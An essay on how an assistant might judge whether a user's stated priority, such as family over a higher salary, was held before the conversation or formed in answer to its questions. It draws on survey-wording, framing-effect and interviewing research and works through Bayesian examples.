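Nobody lied to the user in the job move, so a closer comparison is research on whether an ordinary question changes what people do. In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that students they asked whether they would vote were about 25 percentage points more likely to vote than students they didn't ask. When Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment with a much larger sample in 2003, asking made no difference.

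Across many studies, asking people about a behaviour seems to have a small effect on whether they do it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2016) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomised trials about health and found an effect of 0.06. If half of people would exercise without being asked about it, the larger estimate implies that roughly 59 per cent would exercise after being asked, and the smaller one implies roughly 52 per cent.

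Those averages don't show how often a question creates a view. A person can form a firm opinion and never act on it, or can act because the question reminded them of something they already intended to do. Most of the studies also asked about habits such as exercise, voting and giving blood, where people usually know what they ought to do. A question could do more to shape the user's answer about a decision they have never faced.

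Stating one judgment can also change the next. In *Sometimes It Does Hurt to Ask* (2014), Lee White, Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer showed people two images, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Some people rated both, while others saw both but rated only the second. Rating the first image, rather than just seeing it, made an unpleasant second image seem worse and a pleasant one seem better. So stating a judgment doesn't always make later answers agree with it. A user who has just declared that family comes first might find the salary less appealing than if they had only thought about their family, or might feel they have already given family enough consideration.

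### Three users who all say yes

Suppose the assistant asks three users whether being near family should count for more than income. All three say yes, and their answers to every later rewording of the question match their first.

- *A report of an old endorsement.* Two years ago, this user turned down a similar job and told a friend that no salary was worth living far from their parents. The assistant's question reminds them of this.
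- *A new conclusion from old values.* This user has always thought that people should look after their parents, but nobody has ever offered them more money to move away. They work out the answer while reading the question.
- *A view with no earlier basis.* This user gets on well enough with their family and likes having money, and has no opinion about which should win. The question mentions family first, yes seems the nicer answer, and the user adopts it.

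The user who turned down the earlier job has a prior endorsement, and the user who settled for the nicer answer has given a constructed one. The user who drew a conclusion from old values is harder to classify. Before the assistant asked, they were committed to looking after their parents, but not to putting family above income in this decision. Whether the two count as the same commitment depends on how much reasoning the user needed to get from the first to the second.

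People can sometimes have a view on a question they know almost nothing about. Someone who has vowed never to live more than an hour from their parents has already ruled out a job that would require moving farther away, even if they have never heard of the job. In Smith's political example, a believer in free markets might oppose raising the minimum wage without knowing what it currently is, because they object to having one at all. But if they don't know what a minimum wage is and say no only because "increase" sounds like more government, Smith thinks it may be fair to say that they have an attitude towards government but not towards the minimum wage. There is no obvious place to draw a line between these cases.

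A false belief can also lead someone from old values to a new conclusion, as happened with the Monetary Control Bill. The user may say yes because they assume that moving would leave their parents without help, when their sister would gladly do more. If the assistant's question suggested this assumption, the assistant supplied part of the conclusion, even though the value was the user's own. Rewording the question might never expose the mistake, because the user would make the same assumption each time.

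Long-held values can often support opposite conclusions. The user who believes in looking after their parents may believe just as firmly in providing for their children. If the assistant had asked first about their children's future, they might have prioritized income, and would have had good reasons for that too. On Zaller and Feldman's model, most people are in this position on most issues. The user's reasons would be old and sincere either way, but the question would have influenced which ones they relied on.

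People don't automatically work out what their values imply, even when their opinions seem to fit together. In experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022) found that changing one attitude need not change related ones. This is a reason not to assume that someone who values being close to their parents has, in effect, already decided about the job. There may be no decision for the assistant to find until they work out what that value implies.

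This may matter little if the user only wants help choosing. A sound conclusion from values they have held for years may be as good a basis as an old endorsement, or a better one if it takes account of the actual offer. But an assistant that keeps a record of the user's values should separate what they believed before the conversation, such as "thinks people should look after their parents", from what they concluded during it, such as "puts family before income". The same belief could lead them to take the money in the next decision, when the salary is different and their parents are healthier.

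## How should a surviving answer change the odds of prior endorsement?

An answer survives a wording check if the user gives the same priority in every variant. How strongly that should count as evidence of prior endorsement depends on how often users who had not already endorsed the priority would do the same. Economists have worked on the related problem of how to interpret people's choices when they change with the presentation of the options.

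### Choices that no wording reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed relying only on choices that no such change reverses. Let *d* be a condition of choosing, such as the wording of a question, that may affect what people choose but shouldn't matter to anyone deciding on their behalf. A person unambiguously chooses option *x* over option *y*, written *x* P∗ *y*, if they never choose *y* when *x* is available, whatever *d* is.

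In the job move, *x* is putting family first, *y* is putting income first, and each wording variant is a different *d*. A user who picks family in every variant has unambiguously chosen it. If the user picks family in nine variants and income in the tenth, the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel considered going with the majority in such cases but saw a problem, because anyone can add more conditions. An assistant that uses nine wordings favouring family and one favouring income could produce a nine-to-one majority by itself.

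They also applied the rule to arbitrary starting prices like those in Ariely and colleagues' experiments. Suppose that after one opening question a user would move for any raise above $20,000, and after another only for a raise above $40,000. The user unambiguously chooses to move for $50,000 and to stay for $10,000. For raises between $20,000 and $40,000, the user's choices conflict, so they don't settle whether to move.

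The rule allows some choices to be left out. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors misunderstood their situation, so their choice doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. An assistant could likewise set aside an answer from a user who had misread "less" as "more". But it should have some evidence of the misunderstanding, such as the user saying so, because otherwise it could discard any answer that didn't fit the pattern.

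This rule identifies which choices to respect and gives no evidence about when a user came to hold a view. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices can guide us simply because they are choices, even if they don't reveal a deeper aim. A user who settled on family a minute ago satisfies the rule as well as one who settled on it ten years ago. Another wording could also still reverse an answer that has survived four.

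### What consistent people prefer

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, asked what researchers can learn when each person sees only one version of a choice, as in a split ballot. They call the feature that varies a frame, and they make four assumptions:

1. *Separability.* What a person prefers does not depend on the frame. If someone chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame, because it changes what they want.
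2. *Exogeneity.* Which frame a person gets has nothing to do with how they would choose. Random assignment ensures this.
3. *Consistency.* A person who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
4. *Monotonicity.* If the frame moves anyone, it moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

The inference depends mostly on monotonicity, the assumption that a frame can only push people towards the option it favours. Under this assumption, anyone who chooses the other option would also have chosen it without the frame. Researchers can therefore count the people who chose against each frame, even though nobody answered twice.

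Let *a* be the share who choose an option when the frame pushes against it, and *b* the share who choose it when the frame pushes towards it. Then *a* is also the share who would choose it in both frames, 1 − *b* is the share who would reject it in both, and *b* − *a* is the share who would switch. Among consistent people, the share who prefer the option is

*a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*).

For example, in Krosnick and Schuman's experiment on speeches against democracy, 68.7 per cent of the people who were very certain of their views would allow the speeches when the question said "allow", and 85.7 per cent would not forbid them when it said "forbid". If the change of verb moved people in only one direction, 68.7 per cent would allow the speeches under either verb, 14.3 per cent would forbid them under either, and 17.0 per cent would switch. So 82.8 per cent of the people whose answers would stay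 the same (68.7 out of 83.0) would allow the speeches.

Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives formulas for the sampling error. Only 131 very certain people heard one question and 140 heard the other, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 77 to 89 per cent for the 82.8 per cent figure and about 7 to 27 per cent for the share who would switch.

### If some people move the other way

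Monotonicity is a strong assumption for "forbid" and "allow". The gap between the two verbs can reverse from one question to another, so it may also reverse for some people answering a single question. Goldin and Reck call these people frame-defiers. Here, they would allow the speeches when asked about allowing them but forbid them when asked about forbidding them.

Every frame-defier looks like a consistent person in a split ballot. If they make up a share *f* of the very certain respondents, then *f* of the people who seemed to allow consistently did not, and neither did *f* of those who seemed to forbid consistently. The gap between the two halves stays at 17 points because an equal number of extra people must be switching in the usual direction:

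| Frame-defiers | Allow under both verbs | Forbid under both verbs | Switch | Consistent people who would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.7% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 82.8% |
| 5% | 63.7% | 9.3% | 27.0% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 58.7% | 4.3% | 37.0% | 93.2% |
| 14.3% | 54.4% | 0% | 45.6% | 100% |

So, sampling error aside, at least 17 per cent of people are switchers, and at least 82.8 per cent of consistent people would allow the speeches. Ignoring frame-defiers always pulls the second figure towards 50 per cent, because the method counts half of them on each side.

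Without monotonicity, the option that most people choose in each half of a sample may not be the one most people prefer. In the earlier example, 60 per cent chose family on each form, but it's possible that only 20 per cent would have chosen it on both. If the other 80 per cent actually preferred income, then most people preferred income. Goldin and Reck prove that this can happen in general.

Researchers can check whether a frame has the opposite effect in any subgroup, which would show that monotonicity is false. Goldin and Reck checked employees of different ages, incomes, sexes and ethnicities in a study of pension enrolment and found no reversal. But a subgroup whose average shifts in the usual direction can still include people who moved the other way.

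### Why the calculation doesn't pick out individuals

Suppose one of the very certain respondents said no to the "forbid" question. Even with monotonicity, this person could be one of the 68.7 per cent who would allow the speeches under either verb or one of the 17.0 per cent who would switch. The chance that they are consistent is 68.7 out of 85.7, or about 80 per cent. For someone who said no to the "allow" question, it is 14.3 out of 31.3, or about 46 per cent.

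If monotonicity holds for everybody, anyone who answered against the push must be consistent, whether they said yes to "allow" or yes to "forbid". But one answer per person can't establish that monotonicity holds for everybody, and any of these people could be a frame-defier. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) make a similar point about marketing in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*. People respond differently to things like "best-seller" banners, so without data on individuals it is very hard to tell whom a banner affected.

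An assistant can get data on individuals by asking the same user both versions of a question. Goldin and Reck say this would make it trivial to find the consistent people, except that the order in which someone sees the frames may affect their choices. The assistant no longer has to assume monotonicity, but it has to assume there was no carryover, meaning that the first question didn't influence the second answer.

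It also can't assume that users who switch want the same thing as users who don't. In the pension study, 49 per cent of new employees enrolled when they had to sign up, and 86 per cent did when they had to opt out. Assuming monotonicity, 63 per cent were consistent, and 78 per cent of those preferred to enrol. Groups with a higher share of consistent employees also had a higher share who preferred to enrol. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and ethnicity, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71 per cent of the inconsistent employees preferred to enrol.

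Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the consistency assumption fails when people make the same mistake in every frame. For example, a user might wrongly believe, however the question is worded, that their parents would have no help. Even where the assumption holds, it only lets us infer what a consistent person prefers. The wording check needs the stronger assumption that a consistent person already had the preference before anyone asked.

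### The odds for one user

That stronger assumption doesn't have to be true of everyone if the assistant works with probabilities. Suppose a user has said once that family comes first. There are three hypotheses about this user:

- They put family first before the assistant asked (prior endorsement).
- They formed the view while answering the first question, and now hold it.
- They still have no settled view.

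Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities of these hypotheses before the assistant asks anything more. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be the chances, under each hypothesis, that the answer survives one further variant. If it survives *n* further variants, and surviving one doesn't affect the chance of surviving the next, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of prior endorsement as

*p*₁*s*₁ⁿ / (*p*₁*s*₁ⁿ + *p*₂*s*₂ⁿ + *p*₃*s*₃ⁿ).

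The numerator is the probability that the user had a prior endorsement and passed. The denominator is the probability of passing for any of the three reasons.

No study has measured these quantities for a question like the one about family and income, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative. Let the starting probabilities be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A user with a prior endorsement has a 0.9 chance of surviving each variant, since real commitments sometimes fail. A user with a brand-new view has a chance of 0.85. A user with no settled view might as well be tossing a coin, so their chance is 0.5. The assistant asks two further variants, and the answer survives both:

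| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of surviving both | Before × chance | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior endorsement | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.324 | 0.53 |
| View formed at the first question | 0.30 | 0.7225 | 0.217 | 0.35 |
| No settled view | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.12 |

The probability of prior endorsement rises from 0.40 to 0.53, and the probability of a newly formed view rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The probability of no settled view falls from 0.30 to 0.12. The odds of prior endorsement started at 4 to 3 relative to each alternative. They are now more than 4 to 1 relative to no settled view, but only about 3 to 2 relative to a newly formed view. The assistant can now be fairly confident that the user has a view, but it has learned little about whether the user already held it.

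Asking more variants doesn't help much. With these numbers, an answer would have to survive 34 further variants before the probability of prior endorsement reached 0.9. Only about 3 per cent of users with a prior endorsement would give an answer that survived that many.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the assistant began with a probability of 0.8 for prior endorsement and 0.1 for each of the others, an answer that survived two rewordings would raise the probability of prior endorsement to 0.87. If it began with 0.1 for prior endorsement and 0.6 and 0.3 for the others, the same answer would raise that probability only to 0.14. A few rewordings can't make up for a developer not knowing how many users have already ranked family and income.

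A strong new view might even be more likely to survive than a moderate old one. If the new view had a 0.95 chance of surviving each variant, two survivals would slightly raise the odds that the view is new.

### Waiting for new views to fade

The check would better distinguish old views from newly formed ones if the new ones faded faster. Suppose the assistant waits several weeks before asking the two further variants, and a new view's chance of surviving drops from 0.85 to 0.6 while the other chances stay the same. If the answer survives both variants, the probabilities become 0.64 for prior endorsement, 0.21 for a view formed at the first question and 0.15 for no settled view. The last figure rises only because fewer users with new views pass, so all other users make up a larger share of those who do.

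Old views would probably also become less steady over several weeks, as people's circumstances change. If the chance that a previously endorsed answer survives dropped to 0.8, the probability of prior endorsement after two survivals would be 0.58. Some new views also last, as the political attitudes in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments did for at least a week. If old and new views fade at the same rate, the assistant gains nothing by waiting.

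### Variants that share a weakness

The calculation multiplies the chances for each variant, which is correct only if the variants are independent tests. Stegenga and Menon (2017) state this condition precisely in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*. Suppose two results, *A* and *B*, each support a hypothesis *H*. The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. The ratio for both results together equals the product of their separate ratios if, once we know whether *H* is true, learning *A* doesn't change the probability of *B*.

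Results that share a source of error break this condition. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with different microscopes and after fixing the cells in several ways, but the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artefact. Stegenga and Menon call this kind of agreement pseudorobustness. The hypothesis can still be true, as it was in their other example, early evidence that genes are made of DNA.

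A user's answers to several variants have even more in common than that, since they come from the same person in the same conversation. Suppose that, whatever view they hold, some users do the same on the second further variant as they did on the first, without considering it afresh. Using the earlier numbers, two surviving answers would then give:

| Users who treat the second variant as they did the first | Prior endorsement | View formed at the first question | No settled view |
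|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the second variant adds nothing, and the assistant has effectively asked only one.

A second surviving answer is weaker evidence of prior endorsement if users with new views are more likely to repeat their first answer. Stegenga and Menon show that two results can each support a hypothesis but together count against it. This could happen here if, for example, users with a new view passed both variants 85 per cent of the time and otherwise failed both, while users with an old view considered each variant separately and passed each one 90 per cent of the time. Users with an old view would then pass both 81 per cent of the time, so one surviving answer would slightly favour prior endorsement, but two would slightly favour a new view.

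A developer would need to know how often each kind of user passes both variants, as well as each one alone. Stegenga and Menon think such knowledge is hard to get even in laboratory science.

### Variants that all point one way

Variants can also share a weakness because of how someone wrote them. Suppose the assistant asks:

- "Should being near your family count for more than income here?"
- "Is living close to your parents and sister more important to you than the higher salary?"
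- "Would you put your family ahead of a raise?"

The wording changes each time, but "yes" is always the answer that puts family first. A user who agrees with everything will therefore pass, with the same answers as someone who has put family first for years.

In the example, suppose that a third of the users with no settled view agree with everything, and the rest still toss a coin. If yes means family in both further variants, the probability of prior endorsement after the answer survives both is 0.47, and the probability of no settled view is 0.22. If one variant swaps the priorities, users who agree with everything will contradict themselves on it, and the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.08. Swapping the priorities in one variant therefore improves the check without adding a question.

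Goldin and Reck's appendix gives a more general reason to use opposed wordings. If several frames push people towards the same option with different strengths, and monotonicity holds, anyone who gives the same answer under the two most opposed frames will also give it under every frame in between. Those two frames are therefore enough to identify who is consistent. For a user, this would mean asking one question that leans clearly towards family and another that leans equally clearly towards income.

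But variants that are opposed in one respect may agree in another. Swapping the priorities doesn't rule out that a user says "family" because it is the flattering answer. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that the value of a new test depends on whether it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests did not. The tests can otherwise be similar. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, he tried other kinds of pollen, which ruled out a cause peculiar to the first plant. Then he tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter, something more pollen could not have done.

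By this standard, swapping the question helps rule out a tendency to agree, and reversing the list helps rule out a preference for the first option. Neither does much to rule out the possibility that the user formed the view while answering the first question. A user with a new view will give nearly the same answers as a user with an old one, so further rewordings do little to distinguish them.

Evidence from before the conversation is more like the minerals. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 30 per cent of users with a prior endorsement could find an old message in which they put family above money, and that only 2 per cent of other users could. Finding one would raise the probability of prior endorsement from 0.40 to 0.91, slightly more than 34 surviving answers would. Not finding one would lower it only to 0.32, because most users with a prior endorsement would have no such message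 either.

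## Does an answer that changes with the wording show that nothing was endorsed?

If a user puts family first, then income first when the assistant rewords the question, one could conclude that the user never had a view. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich defended a similar conclusion.

Yankelovich (2004), in *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice*, contrasts "raw opinion", which people offer after about ten minutes' thought, with "public judgment", which they reach by looking at an issue from several sides and facing its trade-offs. People with raw opinions have unstable preferences, contradict themselves and don't fully see what their position would lead to. A poll percentage doesn't show which kind of opinion people hold. For example, support for President Clinton's health care plan averaged 71 per cent across some 17 polls. It fell to 34 per cent when Yankelovich and his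 colleagues pressed people on how firmly they held this view and they began to realise the plan had costs and drawbacks.

In the early 1980s Yankelovich had tried to measure the difference with a Mushiness Index. According to MediaPost's *Mushiness*, written by a later head of his firm, *Time* magazine paid for the two years of research behind it. The index had four items:

- whether the issue affects the person's own life
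- how much the person feels they know about it
- whether they discuss it with others
- how strongly they hold their view, and whether they might change it

*Time* planned to mark mushy results in its own polls but never did. Yankelovich later decided that the idea conflicted with journalists' desire for facts from polls.

None of the four items involves rewording a question. A user with a job offer could score as firm on the first three without having ranked family against income, because the decision affects them, they know their own family, and they have probably talked to their sister about it. The fourth item resembles the follow-up questions in Krosnick and Schuman's surveys, where rewording affected people with strong views about as much as everyone else. So an opinion can be firm in Yankelovich's sense and still change with the wording.

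A changed answer is evidence against prior endorsement, but its strength depends on how often something else causes the change. In the illustrative example from the previous section, a change on at least one of the two further variants would lower the probability of prior endorsement from 0.40 to 0.20 and raise the probability of no settled view from 0.30 to 0.59. Those figures assume that a user with a prior endorsement keeps the same answer on each variant 90 per cent of the time. If users with settled views, old or new, did so only 70 per cent of the time, a change would lower the probability of prior endorsement only to 0.35.

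### Information in the choice of words

A user's answer may change with the wording because the user has learned something from the wording. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie distinguish logically equivalent descriptions, each of which must be true whenever the other is, from information equivalent ones, where a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, but people don't choose between them at random, so a listener may learn something from the choice.

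In one experiment, people rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white had each come up three times, 83 per cent of people whose die had one black side reported how often black came up, compared with 36 per cent of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

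A listener can use this to infer which die was rolled. If the two dice were equally likely, someone who hears "black came up three times out of six" can infer that the die had one black side with a probability of 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 per cent. For someone who hears "white came up three times out of six", the probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 per cent. Although the two reports are logically equivalent, a sensible listener would respond to them differently.

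Listeners do seem to pick up such cues. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one and asked them to pour half the water from one into the other. They then asked some people to put a "half-full" glass on the table and others a "half-empty" one. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started full, and follow-up questions suggested that participants hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

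Wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks of something. People who read about an excellent research team were more likely to report its number of successes than people who read about a terrible team with the same record. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation. An assistant that asks "Should being near your family count for more than income?" may seem to recommend family, and a user who trusts it might reasonably follow that recommendation.

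Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested whether people treat a speaker's choice of wording as advice. In six experiments with 1,211 participants, they varied how free the speaker was to choose the wording and whether the speaker and listener were cooperating or competing. Competition consistently reduced the effect of wording, as expected if people treat wording as advice and distrust advice from a rival. Limiting the speaker's choice reduced the effect only sometimes. An assistant is supposed to be on the user's side, so users have reason to take its wording as advice. They may still do so even if told that it picked the wording at random.

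This explanation works best when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, as a doctor does about survival rates. But the user knows more about their own family than the assistant does. If a hint from the assistant changed which of the two they put first, the change may have been reasonable, but it also suggests the user was still open to advice on the question. The explanation has less support for choices like the disease problem, where Sher and McKenzie wrote that they did not know whether the wording carried important information.

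### Wanting two things that conflict

The user may also have real commitments that don't settle the choice. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual case against changing one's answer when the wording changes assumes that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. They see no good reason for anyone's values to be that precise.

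Suppose a user thinks weekly dinners with their parents are worth somewhere between $10,000 and $20,000 a year in salary, and has never had to be more exact. If the new job pays $15,000 more, the user's values don't favour either choice. Another $500 would settle the matter if the user were exactly indifferent, but here it wouldn't. The user might choose family in one wording and income in another without making a mistake. The same user would refuse to move for $8,000 in every wording, so an assistant that asked only about the $15,000 offer would miss a priority the user holds.

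McKenzie and colleagues call this value imprecision. They distinguish it from value conflict, in which a person accepts two ways of judging the options and has no principle for deciding between them. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying to support his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He might say "stay" when asked about his duties as a son and "go" when asked about his duties as a citizen, but this wouldn't show that he cared about neither.

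The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally prefer one thing to another under one description and reverse the preference under a second, even while knowing that both descriptions fit the same thing. A user might prefer "being there for Mum" to the better job, and prefer the better job to "never leaving home", although both phrases describe the same choice. Each description draws attention to something that matters, and Bermúdez thinks a rational person should be able to see the choice in both ways.

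Bermúdez's critics doubt that attitudes that change with the description count as preferences at all. *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations* (2022) objects that he confuses preferences with the reasons, desires and emotions that go into them, and that a person must weigh those reasons coherently to form a rational preference. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) adds that the people in his examples know that the two descriptions refer to one outcome, so nothing limits their preferences to the outcome under one description.

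The critics seem right about the job offer, because the user will either move or stay, however the offer is described. But the dispute is about whether the user has a preference yet, and both sides can accept that the user's reasons are their own. An assistant could record that the user cares about supporting their mother and about having a life elsewhere, without ranking them.

The defence from incomplete preferences is that the user was not irrational, because they had no complete ranking. If that explains the changed answer, the user had not endorsed "family before income" in this decision, although they may have endorsed both values.

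### Steady answers that contradict each other

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that people's judgments can be stable even when their answers change with the wording. Knobe reports having three intuitions about the disease problem at the same time. The safe programme seems right when the question is about saving people, the gamble seems right when it is about people dying, and it seems impossible for the right answer to differ between the two. At least one of these intuitions must be wrong, but all three are stable. Knobe compares them to a visual illusion, which people still see after they learn it is an illusion.

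If this is happening to a user, they should give the same pair of conflicting answers whenever the assistant repeats the two questions. A user who chose each answer at random from two options would repeat both answers only a quarter of the time. Repeating the questions could therefore help distinguish a user with conflicting views from one with no view, provided the user isn't just remembering their earlier answers.

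The assistant could also show the user both answers and ask about the difference. Kahneman and Tversky believed that people who see their own conflicting answers want to be consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the pair supported this only with anecdotes. In two experiments that Frisch reported in 1993, some people answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. Of these people, 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in the other said that they should have treated the versions alike. The rest did not think they had made an error.

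McKenzie and colleagues got a similar result with ground beef described as "85% lean" and then as "15% fat". They asked people how lean it was compared with other beef, and 45 per cent gave different ratings under the two descriptions. When everyone saw the descriptions side by side and could revise their ratings, only 15 per cent changed one. Asked how reasonable it was to give different ratings, people who had done so averaged 6.4 on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, and the others averaged 3.3. Arguments for and against consistency then led only 2 per cent to change their ratings.

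So an assistant shouldn't assume that a user who gave two different answers considers one of them a mistake. But the beef experiment is only a rough guide to values, because a label can help people judge how fatty the beef is compared with other beef, while the assistant's wording is poor evidence of what the user endorsed last month.

### When the new wording adds a reason

In Yankelovich's figures for the Clinton plan, people changed their minds because they came to see its costs, not because interviewers described it in different but equivalent terms. Many of them may have wanted everyone to have health insurance both before and after the interview, but decided that this plan was too expensive. In Yankelovich's terms, their support was raw opinion because they hadn't considered what the plan would cost, but there could still have been a commitment behind it.

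Pollsters have a standard test for opinions like this, the counterargument question. They ask for a person's position, present an argument against it, and ask whether the person still holds it. In March 2017 the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research organisation, asked whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. When interviewers told supporters that some people would then pay for benefits they didn't use, 28 per cent gave up their position. When they told opponents that plans with maternity care could become unaffordable for people who needed it without the requirement, 43 per cent gave up theirs.

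Across 287 counterargument questions from American polls between 1973 and March 2018, an average of 38 per cent of people left their first position, either by taking the other side, saying they didn't know or refusing to answer. The rate ranged from 2 to 86 per cent. It tended to be lower on familiar subjects, such as retirement and war, and higher among people who had first favoured a proposal, in online surveys, and after earlier counterarguments. In a statistical model of these results, the predicted rate was 21 per cent for people who opposed a proposal about a military conflict, early in an offline interview and with no earlier counterarguments. It was 60 per cent for people who favoured a proposal on a less familiar subject, late in an online survey and after three counterarguments.

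The Clinton result is fairly ordinary by that standard. Support fell from 71 to 34 per cent, so if the same people answered throughout, at least 52 per cent of the plan's supporters abandoned it. That is above the average for counterarguments but well within the range.

These rates measure resistance to argument, so a person who changed their answer may still have had a real view. An unchanged answer doesn't show commitment either, since the argument may have been weak. People seemed to change strongly held views somewhat less often, though the evidence for this was weak. The raw rates also include anyone who would have changed their answer if the interviewer had asked again without giving an argument.

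Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you still put family first if it meant you couldn't afford a home of your own?" If the user now chooses income, the assistant learns something useful about how much they would give up to stay near their family, but little about whether they already put family first under the conditions they had in mind.

The line between rewording a question and adding to it isn't sharp. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe techniques that range from a slight change of grammar to an entirely different message. A rough test is whether the new version contains anything the user could dispute. Changing "Should family count for more than income?" to "Should income count for less than family?" adds nothing to dispute. But if the new version also said that putting family first would leave the user unable to afford a home, the user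 could reply that they would be able to afford one anyway.

Sometimes answers differ because the two questions were about different things. Gallup's *The Scientific Approach to Question Wording Differences* discusses one poll in which Americans generally supported the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, and another in which many worried about losing civil liberties to anti-terrorism measures. The article, by a senior scientist at the polling firm, rejects as "nonsense" the idea that such differences show there is nothing real to measure. Here, the differences suggest that people wanted the government to fight terrorism but didn't want it to go too far. One person could consistently hold both views, and a pollster who asked only one of the questions would have missed one of them.

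### "Near your family" and "near your ageing parents"

An assistant can add something to a question with a single word. Suppose it first asks whether being near family should count for more than income, and the user says no. Later it asks the same about being near ageing parents, and the user says yes.

This user may have believed throughout that they should live close by if their parents need them, but not just for company. "Your family" made them think of Sunday lunches and of a sister who can drive their parents to the hospital, while "your ageing parents" made them think of the next ten years. The word "ageing" gave them no new information, since they already knew how old their parents were, but it changed which facts they had in mind. The same value gives different answers when applied to different pictures of their parents' future.

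The assistant can check this by fixing the facts. It could ask whether income or family should count for more if the user's parents stay well for the next five years, and then if one of them comes to need regular help. If the user chooses income in the first case and family in the second, whether the assistant writes "your family" or "your ageing parents", the value is steady and the uncertainty is about their parents' health, so it would be useful to find out more about that. If the answers still change with the wording, the user may be reacting to the word "ageing" rather than applying a rule about when their parents need them.

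Before it reads a changed answer as a lack of endorsement, an assistant should rule out at least four other causes:

- *Misreading.* The user may have misread a word, or understood "count for more" differently in the two questions. The assistant can ask what the user took each question to mean.
- *A different mapping onto the options.* The user's view may be the same both times but fit the available answers differently, as Holleman found with "forbid" and "allow". If the user also says how much more one consideration counts than the other, and that stays about the same, their view probably hasn't moved.
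- *New information.* The wording may have supplied a fact, brought one to mind or sounded like advice, or the user may have learned something between the two questions. The assistant can ask what the user was assuming each time, then ask again with the same assumption in both versions.
- *A real conflict of values.* Each wording may have appealed to a different commitment. If so, the user should recognise both when they see their answers side by side, and have trouble choosing between them. This is hard to distinguish from the ordinary case in which people have reasons on both sides and answer from whichever come to mind, unless the user can point to times when each commitment guided what they did.

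The assistant needs some sign from the user before it attributes a changed answer to one of these causes, just as it does with a suspected misreading. Otherwise, no answer could ever count against prior endorsement. The strongest evidence that a user had not ranked family against income would be that they understood both questions, made the same assumptions each time, felt no conflict, and still chose whichever option came first.

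## Can a chatbot reword and follow up without leading the user?

To find out why an answer changed, an assistant has to ask what the user understood, what they were assuming and whether they felt torn. Each follow-up can steer the user as easily as the first question. Survey interviewers faced the same problem long before chatbots, and researchers still disagree about how much freedom interviewers should have.

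### Neutral probes and clarification

Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione's 1990 handbook, *Standardized Survey Interviewing*, sets out the usual rules for standardised interviewing. Interviewers read every respondent the same questions, exactly as written. If an answer is unclear or incomplete, they repeat the question or use a neutral probe, such as "How do you mean that?" or "Anything else?" They never suggest an answer or show what they think of the one they get. If a respondent asks what a word means, the standard reply is "Whatever it means to you."

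In the job move, the difference might look like this:

| User's reply | Neutral follow-up | Leading follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "It depends." | "What does it depend on?" | "On whether your parents need you?" |
| "Family, I suppose." | "Can you tell me more about that?" | "So you'd regret moving away?" |
| "What do you mean by 'count for more'?" | "Whatever it means to you." | "Would you feel guilty if you left?" |

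A leading follow-up may contain a correct guess, but a user who agrees because the guess is correct gives the same reply as a user who is just going along with it.

Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad argued that standardised interviewing keeps the words of a question constant but not their meaning. In a 1997 experiment, they asked people survey questions about fictional situations, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Some situations were hard to classify, such as the purchase of a floor lamp, which may or may not count as furniture. In these cases, people answered correctly 28 per cent of the time under standardised rules and 87 per cent of the time under conversational interviewing, in which interviewers could explain the survey's definitions. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) cites later research in which conversational interviewing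 also improved answers to opinion questions.

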